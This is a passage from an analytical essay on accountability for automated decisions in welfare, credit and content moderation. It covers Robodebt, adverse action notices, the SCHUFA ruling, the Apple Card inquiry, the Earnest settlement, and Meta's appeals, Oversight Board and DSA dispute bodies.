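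Getting compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, sued with others in 2015. The state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline, and a lower court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the clock had started only when the state took people's property, not when it sent the notices. The state then argued that it could not be sued for damages for violating the right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The court rejected this 4–3 in July 2022. Three months later the state, which had already refunded about $21 million, agreed to pay another $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024.

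### Designed or emergent

Diffusion was mostly a by-product of the design that people later found useful. The officials in these records give savings, fraud and staff shortages as their reasons for automating, and none is shown choosing automation because it would make blame hard to place. The Australian documents do show officials concealing a legal problem to keep the savings, then using the scheme's complexity to protect themselves once the complaints began. The Dutch managers who shelved Palmen's memo seem to have done something similar.

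The cases also help assess Levi's objection that powerful people can hear a complaint and ignore it. Poor communication explains much of what happened before Robodebt reached full scale, including Cabinet's approval of it, although Withnell caused some of this deliberately. It can't explain why the department continued in 2017 and 2018. By then the department had the tribunal decisions, the newspaper stories and its own staff's emails, so better complaint channels would have added little to what it knew. It stopped when it faced a public court ruling that it could not ignore.

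Elish's moral crumple zone is largely missing from these cases. The inquiries did not blame front-line staff, perhaps because software had replaced them at the step where they would have signed something. Colleen Taylor was one of the few people who came out of the Royal Commission with credit. There was not much of a responsibility gap either. Anyone could have predicted with simple arithmetic that averaging would fail for people with irregular work, and Human Services had measured how often it did. The Dutch model is a better candidate for a responsibility gap, but somebody chose to include nationality as an input.

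In all three countries, recipients bore the cost for years before it passed to taxpayers. The decision-makers lost at most their posts or reputations. A department has little financial reason to listen to early complaints if it expects the treasury to pay for its mistakes long after the responsible managers have moved on.

### Two schemes that stopped sooner

In 2025 HMRC used travel data to suspend parents' child benefit before hearing from them. It had dropped its employment check, so it couldn't see that many of them were still working in the UK. Some had flown out from Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records showed a departure and no return. Journalists reported the cases in the autumn. Within weeks HMRC apologised, brought back the employment check and began giving parents a month to reply before it stopped their payments.

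The UK had some advantages over Australia that did not depend on better governance. Parents could prove they lived in the UK much more easily than Australians could find five-year-old payslips, and a family whose records wrongly placed them in Dublin makes an easy news story. HMRC also had no billion-pound saving to lose by dropping the faulty step.

Amsterdam did better by testing its model before adopting it. The city had built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that an early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In a 2023 pilot on about 1,600 real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more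 often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it that November, before it had become the normal way to check applications and while the officials who had commissioned it were still there to explain why it had failed.

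## Credit: whether a duty to give reasons keeps lenders answerable

In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials who checked a parent's application could not see why the model had scored it highly, so they could not have explained the score to the parent. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Credit is therefore a good test of whether a duty to give reasons keeps an organisation answerable.

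### The adverse action notice

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status, religion and age. It also requires a lender that rejects an applicant to send an "adverse action notice". According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and explains them in *Comment for 1002.9*. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision.

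Under Regulation B, as quoted on BankersOnline, a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its "internal standards or policies". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason, even one that looks strange, such as the age of the applicant's car.

In other ways the duty is light. The CFPB doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it says more than four are unlikely to help. The notice rules also don't require lenders to reconsider their decisions.

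### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Suppose a lender gives points for five factors and accepts anyone who scores at least 200. An applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 55 | +5 | 75 | −15 |
| Share of card limits used | 20 | 45 | −25 | 50 | −30 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | −10 | 38 | −13 |
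| Income | 45 | 40 | +5 | 42 | +3 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 28 | +2 | 29 | +1 |
| Total | 180 | 203 | −23 | 234 | −54 |

The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, and any other method that gives much the same results. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below applicants in general. If the lender gives two reasons, one is "share of card limits used" under either method. The other is "length of credit history" if she is compared with those who just passed, or "missed payments" if she is compared with all applicants.

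Both notices would be lawful, but she would learn different things from them. Her payment record is worse than the average applicant's but better than that of people who passed by only a few points. The comparison with people who narrowly passed seems more useful to her, because she wants to know what kept her from passing.

Neither notice has to tell her what would have been enough. Suppose the scorecard gives 45 points to anyone who uses less than 30% of their card limits. Paying down her cards would raise her total to 205, and she would pass. Bringing her credit history up to the average of applicants who narrowly passed would take years and leave her at 190. The lender could easily work out both totals, but it can lawfully give her only the names of the two factors.

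### Why a complex model is harder to explain

In this scorecard, the points for card use are the same whatever the applicant's income, so the lender can see what each factor contributed. In a learned model, the effect of one input may depend on the others, and many inputs carry overlapping information.

Suppose such a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. She owes $9,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, and she moved house recently. The model uses both the amount she owes and the percentage of her combined limit she has used. To find the reasons for the refusal, the lender replaces her details with typical ones and runs the model again.

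| What the lender replaces | Predicted risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | – |
| Amount owed on cards | 11% | 1 point |
| Share of card limits used | 11% | 1 point |
| Time at current address | 10% | 2 points |
| Amount owed and share used together | 5% | 7 points |

Paying off her cards would get her the loan, while staying put would still leave her at 10%. Yet if the lender tests the model by changing one input at a time, her recent move looks like the main reason she was refused. This happens because the two card inputs substitute for each other, so the model's output barely changes when only one of them does. The test also uses combinations of inputs that hardly any real applicant has. Someone who owed $9,000 but used only 10% of her limits would need limits of $90,000.

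A common alternative, Shapley values, averages an input's effect over every order in which the lender could replace the inputs. If her address is worth 2 points whatever else the lender changes, each card input gets 3.5 points and both rank above her address. This answer is better, but it depends on how many overlapping inputs the model has. If seven measures of card debt shared the 7 points equally, each would get 1 point and her address would rank first again.

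The lender could treat all the card measures as one reason. Someone would still have to decide which inputs belong together, and the CFPB's two methods don't help with that, because they assume every factor has its own score. So a lender with a complex model can still give honest reasons, but it has more choice about what they will be.

### The Apple Card dispute

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, decided who got a card and on what terms, and ran customer service, although Apple's advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". The bank used what the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) calls a complex underwriting model.

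That November the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs also made new cardholders wait six months for a higher limit. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife, and added, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though," as quoted by PaymentsJournal. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait.

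The New York regulator then analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It looked for deliberate discrimination and for disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for a protected group. It found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the bank could identify the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. Couples who thought their finances were identical often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them had taken out the mortgage.

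This is strong evidence against the charge that Goldman Sachs treated similar men and women differently. It can't show that credit records are fair to women, because the analysis compared people with similar records. If only the husband took out the mortgage, his wife will tend to have a thinner credit record, even if they both paid it reliably. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality.

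The finding also does little to answer the complaint about the agent on the phone. The bank could explain its decisions, but it did so to a regulator with legal powers, more than a year before the public learned the outcome. Wozniak and Heinemeier Hansson could embarrass the bank in front of a large audience, which most customers can't do. The regulator thought the sudden change of policy proved that Goldman Sachs could have reviewed limits sooner, and it noted that the bank had been under pressure to meet a launch date.

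The bank had not broken the duty to give reasons either. The regulator pointed out that federal law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not why they grant a particular amount or set particular terms, so a woman whose limit was one-twentieth of her husband's had no right to know why. If she had believed the advertisements, she might also have complained to Apple, which had not set the limit.

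### Lenders and credit bureaus

Many lenders rely on a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports and scores. The lender and the bureau can each refer a rejected applicant to the other. American law addresses this by making the lender responsible for giving reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, according to rules reproduced by RegAlert. The CFPB doesn't accept a list of the main factors in a credit score as a substitute for the reasons for the refusal, so the lender can't use the bureau's score to avoid explaining its decision.

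In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA's score is a statistical estimate of how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. But a client generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated a score, so it couldn't have explained the score to her either.

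The case, usually called SCHUFA, reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and turned on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

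- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If scoring only prepared the way for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation. The bank might owe her one, but it wouldn't have one to give. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

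The ruling also makes it harder to escape the GDPR by having an employee click "approve", a loophole Green found in many oversight policies. If the employee nearly always follows the score, the company that produced the score has already made a decision. By the same reasoning, an EU benefits agency's vendor might owe claimants an explanation if caseworkers approved almost every case it flagged. A similar question arises when employers buy software to screen job applicants.

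The weakness is that everything depends on how the lender uses the score, which the applicant can't see. A bank could say that it weighs the score against many other factors. To prove otherwise, the applicant would need to know how often the bank lends to people with similar scores, and only the bank has those figures.

### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it had to tell CK nothing more, and lost in October 2019.

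That judgment was final, but CK still didn't get her explanation. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already told her enough, even though it had told her nothing more since then. The information was also hard to believe because, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it showed that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had found that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

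CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said this included her personal data, the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. To let her check these, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that the company must explain, in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The company can't avoid giving this explanation by arguing that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

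A lender could tell the scorecard applicant, "You would have passed if you had used less than 30% of your card limits." This is much more useful than the name of a factor. It also suits complex models, since the lender can test the statement by changing the inputs and running the model again, as long as the lender changes overlapping inputs together. But several changes might each have been enough, and the lender would choose which to mention.

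Companies keep some protection for trade secrets, but they must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. This is a reasonable compromise, though applicants must depend on officials having the time and skill to check a scoring model. The CJEU doesn't decide such disputes itself, and it sent CK's case back to Vienna more than five years after she had won.

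### American rules since 2025

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. This removed a plain official warning that a model's complexity is no defence, but lenders must still give specific reasons because ECOA and Regulation B require them, with no exception for complex models.

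A larger change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB issued a rule stating that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. On its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB argues that this makes Regulation B consistent with the statute. NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the rule, gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, claiming that the CFPB had exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor), but they did not seek a preliminary injunction, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,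 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, thinks it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

The rule matters for notices because each applicant sees only her own. She can't tell from that notice whether a factor counts mostly against Black applicants or against women. To find out, somebody has to compare thousands of decisions, as the New York regulator did, and lenders now have less reason to do this themselves. In May 2026 the CFPB also removed the reasons for refusals from the data that small-business lenders must report.

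States can still bring cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest had used a scorecard for refinancing student loans, whose factors and weights its staff had chosen. Until September 2017 one factor was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged in the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations.

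Applicants could not have learned this reliably from their notices. Employees who rejected an applicant picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times left out educational factors that the models scored. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest also tried using a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce any, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result. An applicant rejected because of her college might therefore have been told that the reason was her income, with no way to tell that this was false.

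Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate, use models that people can interpret, and have a way to check every reason on every notice. It must also test its models for unfair outcomes each year. The money went to the state, and the attorney general can choose whether to give some of it to consumers. Her case on the college default rate relied partly on ECOA, which the CFPB's new rule would weaken if courts accept it, and partly on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which the rule does not affect.

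### What an applicant can do with a reason

Reasons help most when the lender has the facts wrong. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A woman who is refused credit for "missed payments" and has never missed one knows to check her file. The benefits claimant could likewise have sent in her payslips straight away if the agency's letter had mentioned her March wages. But correcting a credit file can take a long time, and the lender doesn't have to reopen the application afterwards.

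Reasons can also help people qualify later. In June 2020 Goldman Sachs and Apple began inviting some rejected applicants to join "Path to Apple Card", which gave them step-by-step instructions, such as to pay off overdue balances. These instructions went well beyond the list of factors that the law requires. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 (about 7%) had been approved, while almost a third of participants were on course for approval within weeks. Some participants would have paid off their debts anyway, so these figures don't show how much the instructions helped.

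Being given a reason helps an applicant much less when the lender's rule is bad. A graduate can't change which college she went to, and a lender that has decided to score colleges has no duty to hear her objection. Under the GDPR, she can also contest an automated decision and have a person review it, but this helps only if the reviewer has the authority to depart from the scorecard.

For most rejected applicants, then, an American notice records the decision but gives them no way to change it. In Bovens's terms, the lender has to explain itself, but the applicant can't question it, and she can impose consequences only by suing or persuading a regulator to act. The duty is still worth having because a lender that must give true reasons has to be able to find them, which is an argument against buying a model nobody can interpret. It also gave Massachusetts grounds to act when the reasons were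 false.

Unlike a benefits claimant, a rejected borrower can also apply to another lender. This protects her less if both lenders buy their scores from the same bureau, since any mistake in her file will count against her again.

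## Content moderation: whether appeals and outside bodies restore accountability

A shopkeeper whose customers all follow her on Instagram can't change platforms as easily as a borrower can change lenders, but she has more ways to complain. She can appeal to the platform and sometimes to an outside body, and in the EU the law gives her further rights. These routes reverse millions of decisions, but it is less clear whether they change the rules and models that caused the mistakes.

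### How one post disappeared

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, banned most female nudity but expressly allowed it for this purpose. A classifier trained to recognise nudity removed the post anyway, and according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, no person was involved. Facebook's notice to the user quoted Instagram's guidelines, which left out the exception, and so wrongly implied that the post had broken the rules.

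The user appealed to Facebook, which had warned that it couldn't offer everyone a human review during the pandemic. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook had set up to rule on such disputes. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board selected the case.

This post skipped the human review that many others go through. In those cases, software only flags the post, and a reviewer, who usually works for a contractor, decides whether to remove it.

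| Step | Who can restore the post | Who can change what caused the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Meta's policy staff, by accepting that an exception applies | Meta's policy staff |
| Classifier | Nobody, until the user appeals | Meta's engineers, who train it and decide how sure it must be before it removes a post |
| Contractor's reviewer | The reviewer, if the post reaches her | Nobody at the contractor |
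| Internal appeal | A reviewer, or software that rechecks the post | Nobody who handles the appeal |
| Oversight Board | The Board, whose rulings on single posts bind Meta | Meta, which must answer the Board's recommendations within 60 days but can reject them |
| EU dispute body | Meta, if it accepts the body's ruling | Meta |

A reviewer can't change Meta's policy, but one mistaken decision can lead to the removal of many posts. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta may add it to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removes every copy that anyone posts. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* gives the example of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly judged to break the rules. The Board urged Meta to recheck any banked image whose removals users often appealed successfully. Meta has since built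 a tool to detect spikes in wrongful matches. In this case, appeals can correct the cause of the error as well as the individual removal.

### Moderators who work for someone else

In 2021 The New York Times reported that Accenture, a consultancy, had become Facebook's biggest content moderation partner, under contracts worth at least $500 million a year that also covered other services. In such arrangements, the platform writes the rules and the contractor hires, pays and disciplines the people who apply them. A reviewer who notices that the nudity rule keeps catching medical images can tell her supervisor, who can't change the rule either. The contractor also has little reason to push for a change, because the platform pays it to apply the rules as written.

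The split also makes it harder for moderators to know whom to hold responsible for their own treatment. Sama, an outsourcing firm, employed people in Nairobi to review Facebook posts until it gave up the work in early 2023. More than 180 of them sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, which took over, alleging that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and Majorel had refused to hire them. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. In June 2023 a judge provisionally treated Meta as the main employer and Sama as its agent. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

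That ruling gave the moderators a forum that could question Meta, but did not decide whether Meta owed them anything. Even if they win, Meta will have answered to them but not to the users whose posts they review.

Contractors may matter less in future. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to large language models over the next few years and have people review less of the work that is easy to automate. In one test, such models were better than both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. The models may well make fewer mistakes, but fewer people will be reading posts and able to notice a bad rule.

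### Why restoring the post did not end the case

Facebook asked the Board to drop the breast cancer case. It argued that it had restored the post, so nobody still disagreed about whether the post should stay up. It also thought it did not matter whether software or a person had made the mistake.

The Board rejected both arguments. Its charter only required the user and Facebook to disagree at the point when the user ran out of internal appeals. If they had to still disagree after that, Facebook could end any case by correcting the error once the Board had pointed it out, and the Board would become one more stage of Facebook's own appeals process. The Australian government tried something similar when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt as zero before a judge could rule on averaging. Facebook also restored the post in December, too late for the October campaign it was made for.

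Because the Board kept the case, it could ask Facebook to fix the classifier. The Board believed the classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in the picture in Portuguese. Facebook disputed this in Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that people who post forbidden nudity also use those words to evade the classifier, so it couldn't exempt every picture that contained them. The classifier had also been trained on few genuine examples. The Board had no independent access to the classifier, so it could not easily determine which explanation was right.

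In July 2021, Facebook improved its moderation software's detection of breast cancer posts. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. If that month was typical, one user's complaint has led to human review of about 30,000 posts a year. The number of those posts that reviewers left up would better measure the benefit, but this is still the best example of an outside body changing a model.

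Facebook was less willing to accept requests that would have exposed its error rate. It agreed to improve detection, clarify Instagram's guidelines and write clearer notices. But it promised only to assess whether it could do three other things: guarantee a human appeal for automated nudity removals, tell users when software had made the decision, and publish how often human reviewers reversed automated removals. It said it typically let software remove posts only when the software was at least as accurate as its human reviewers. Facebook's reply didn't address the Board's request for continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals.

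### Sixty-five decisions a year

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and decided 65 cases, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, short rulings the Board issues when Meta has already admitted its mistake.

The number of removals is far larger. Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals in the third quarter of 2025 was wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news aggregator's summary of Meta's report, puts the wrongful removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. With Meta's error rates of about 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, this implies roughly 490 million removals in those three months. Meta wrongly removed about 400 items a minute, or about 65 every ten seconds.

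The Board can therefore help most users only through its recommendations. Its annual report records how far Meta had carried them out by August 2025.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
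| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Board's five-year review claims that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. The table supports that figure only if it includes promises Meta is still working on and changes Meta hasn't proved it made. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80%, but this includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta has only agreed to explore. By the strictest count, Meta has implemented 19%, or 34% including partial changes. These lower figures will probably rise, because some recommendations are recent and take years to carry out.

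A single recommendation can still affect many people. At the Board's suggestion, Meta now lets people who break a less serious rule for the first time take a short course instead of receiving a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. Nearly 3 million people started the course during three months in early 2025, and more than 80% finished it.

Meta also funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, through a trust. Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed, which protects the Board from punishment for any one ruling, but it can decide not to renew the funding. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reported that Meta considered abandoning the Board before giving it $13 million in new funding. The Board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

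### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill in the same way. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary, the European Commission enforces the act against the largest platforms, those that 10% of the EU population visit each month, while national authorities deal with smaller ones.

A platform must give the user a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account. It must also run an internal complaints system. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow its ruling.

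Users have complained to platforms about 165 million moderation decisions since the EU's rules took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law, so in those cases the same company writes the rule, applies it and hears the first complaint.

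The 30% average covers very different businesses. Using the platforms' own figures, Maynard found in a blog post that the shopping site SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided, while YouTube did so in 9.6%. A high rate could mean that a platform listens to complaints or that its original decisions are poor, and a low rate like YouTube's could mean that it makes few mistakes or rarely admits them.

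Dispute bodies offer an outside check on platforms, though few people use them. Across the EU, they reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, has grown quickly since then. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Decisions took 65 days on average.

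The Centre ruled for users in 88% of these decisions, mostly by default. In 7,378 of them, or 72% of the total, the platform had not sent the material that the Centre needed to review, so the Centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining the case. It was able to examine the other 2,907 disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The 59% figure is not an estimate of platforms' overall error rate, because users and campaign groups choose which cases to bring.

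Even when a user wins, the platform may not act on the ruling. The Centre ruled on more than 1,000 posts that three anti-hate groups wanted platforms to take down, and disagreed with the platforms in 68% of these cases. It knew of only a handful in which the platform had then complied. But when a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with blurred nipples, the Centre ruled for the photographer and Meta restored the image in March 2026. Platforms don't consistently tell the Centre what they do with its rulings, so nobody outside the platforms can calculate a full compliance rate.

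The Commission can impose consequences that dispute bodies can't. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over how hard it was to report illegal content and challenge decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to put its reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20 (*EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This should bring in more complaints, but it doesn't oblige Meta to follow a dispute body's rulings. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly "Meta makes superficial improvements") that it also leaves the problem of unjustified account bans unsolved.

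### When the platform bans the whole account

Losing an account can mean losing years of photographs, contact with friends and a source of income. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. Three of the accounts were restored after the BBC raised them with Meta's press office. Meta admitted wrongly suspending some Facebook groups but denied that it had a wider problem.

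An account ban is harder to challenge than the removal of one post. By March 2026 users had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, and over 5,000 were eligible. The platforms supplied enough material for the Centre to decide fewer than 150 of these, and it disagreed with the ban in about a third of those it decided. More than 4,600 of the eligible disputes concerned Facebook or Instagram, and Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content that led to a ban, which would also make it hard for them to explain the ban to the user.

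The Oversight Board took its first account case only in 2026, and more than 750 people and groups sent comments. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, many users told the Board that software seemed to have made the decision alone, even on appeal. Platforms often give users no way to check whether this impression is correct.

*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the Oversight Board's review of Meta's ban on an account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta itself referred the case to the Board. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta's unclear rules and its handling of appeals. It recommended that Meta give banned users detailed reasons, tell them whether automation played a part and let them argue their case in writing. The journalist also had trouble being heard,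 as Meta looked at the threats properly only after she complained to employees she knew.

On 2 December 2026 the Board announced another account case, about an Instagram profile that showed Romanian fascist leaders and had a racial slur in its name. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) reports that Meta also referred this case and that the banned user never appealed. Both cases raise questions about how to punish extremists and people who make threats. Neither involves a user banned by mistake, which is what many of the complaints are about.

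When Meta wrongly penalises a prominent account, the Oversight Board may comment publicly, but an ordinary user with the same problem can't count on that. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company blamed technical glitches. The Oversight Board (2026) replied that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and asked why the account wasn't on the company's list of accounts that a person must check before any penalty. The Board also criticised restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election.

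### Whether complaints change the system

On a favourable reading, these bodies once again let complaints reach people who can act on them. The breast cancer case supports this, since one user's complaint led engineers to improve a model. So does the tool that looks for wrongful matches in the image banks. The fifty million reversals also matter to the people who got their posts back, whether or not the platform learned anything.

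On a more sceptical reading, the appeals process is part of an accountability sink. It lets angry users complain and lets the platform say it offers redress, while the rules and models stay the same. Default decisions fit this description well, because a banned user can fill in the form, wait two months and win, yet remain banned.

Outside bodies seem to restore accountability better for some kinds of mistake than for others. They have had some success where a post is easy to examine and the remedy is a better classifier or a clearer rule. They have achieved much less on account bans, where the platform controls the evidence and often doesn't supply it.

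Management decisions can have a larger effect than any appeal. In January 2025 Meta decided to allow more speech and began to use automated removal more selectively. By the third quarter, weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90%, according to Particle.news. Meta's Oversight Board had long urged the company to remove less legitimate speech and may have influenced the decision, but the speed of the change shows how much control executives already had. The figure leaves out harmful posts that Meta wrongly left up. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed posts that platforms had kept after users reported them as hate speech, and judged that 70% broke the platforms' own rules.

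The number of reversals doesn't show whether a platform is learning from its mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 10,000 medical pictures in a year, 2,000 users appeal, and the platform restores all of their posts. The other 8,000 pictures stay down. If the classifier wrongly removes another 10,000 the next year, the platform has absorbed the complaints without learning from them. If it wrongly removes only 1,000, and a fifth of those users appeal successfully, reversals will fall from 2,000 to 200. But they could also fall to 200 because the platform hid the appeal button, even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

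To tell these apart, someone has to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed, and compare the error rate for each rule before and after the complaints. Meta now publishes part of this. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of removals that were correct in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's figure was just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so its share of wrongful removals fell by roughly a third. But these headline figures combine decisions made by software with those made by reviewers, and they cover posts, not account bans. Averages can also hide brief spikes in errors, such as the one in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

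Outsiders would also need to know what share of wrongly banned users get their accounts back, how long it takes, and how many succeed without help from a journalist or a friend at the company. Platforms could start by disclosing how many users they let back in among the 7,378 default decisions, most of which were about suspended accounts.

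## Vendors, deployers and AI agents: whether the answerable party can be found

When Instagram bans a user's account, the user at least knows which company did it. Many other automated decisions come from systems that several firms helped build, and each firm can truthfully say it supplied only a part.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

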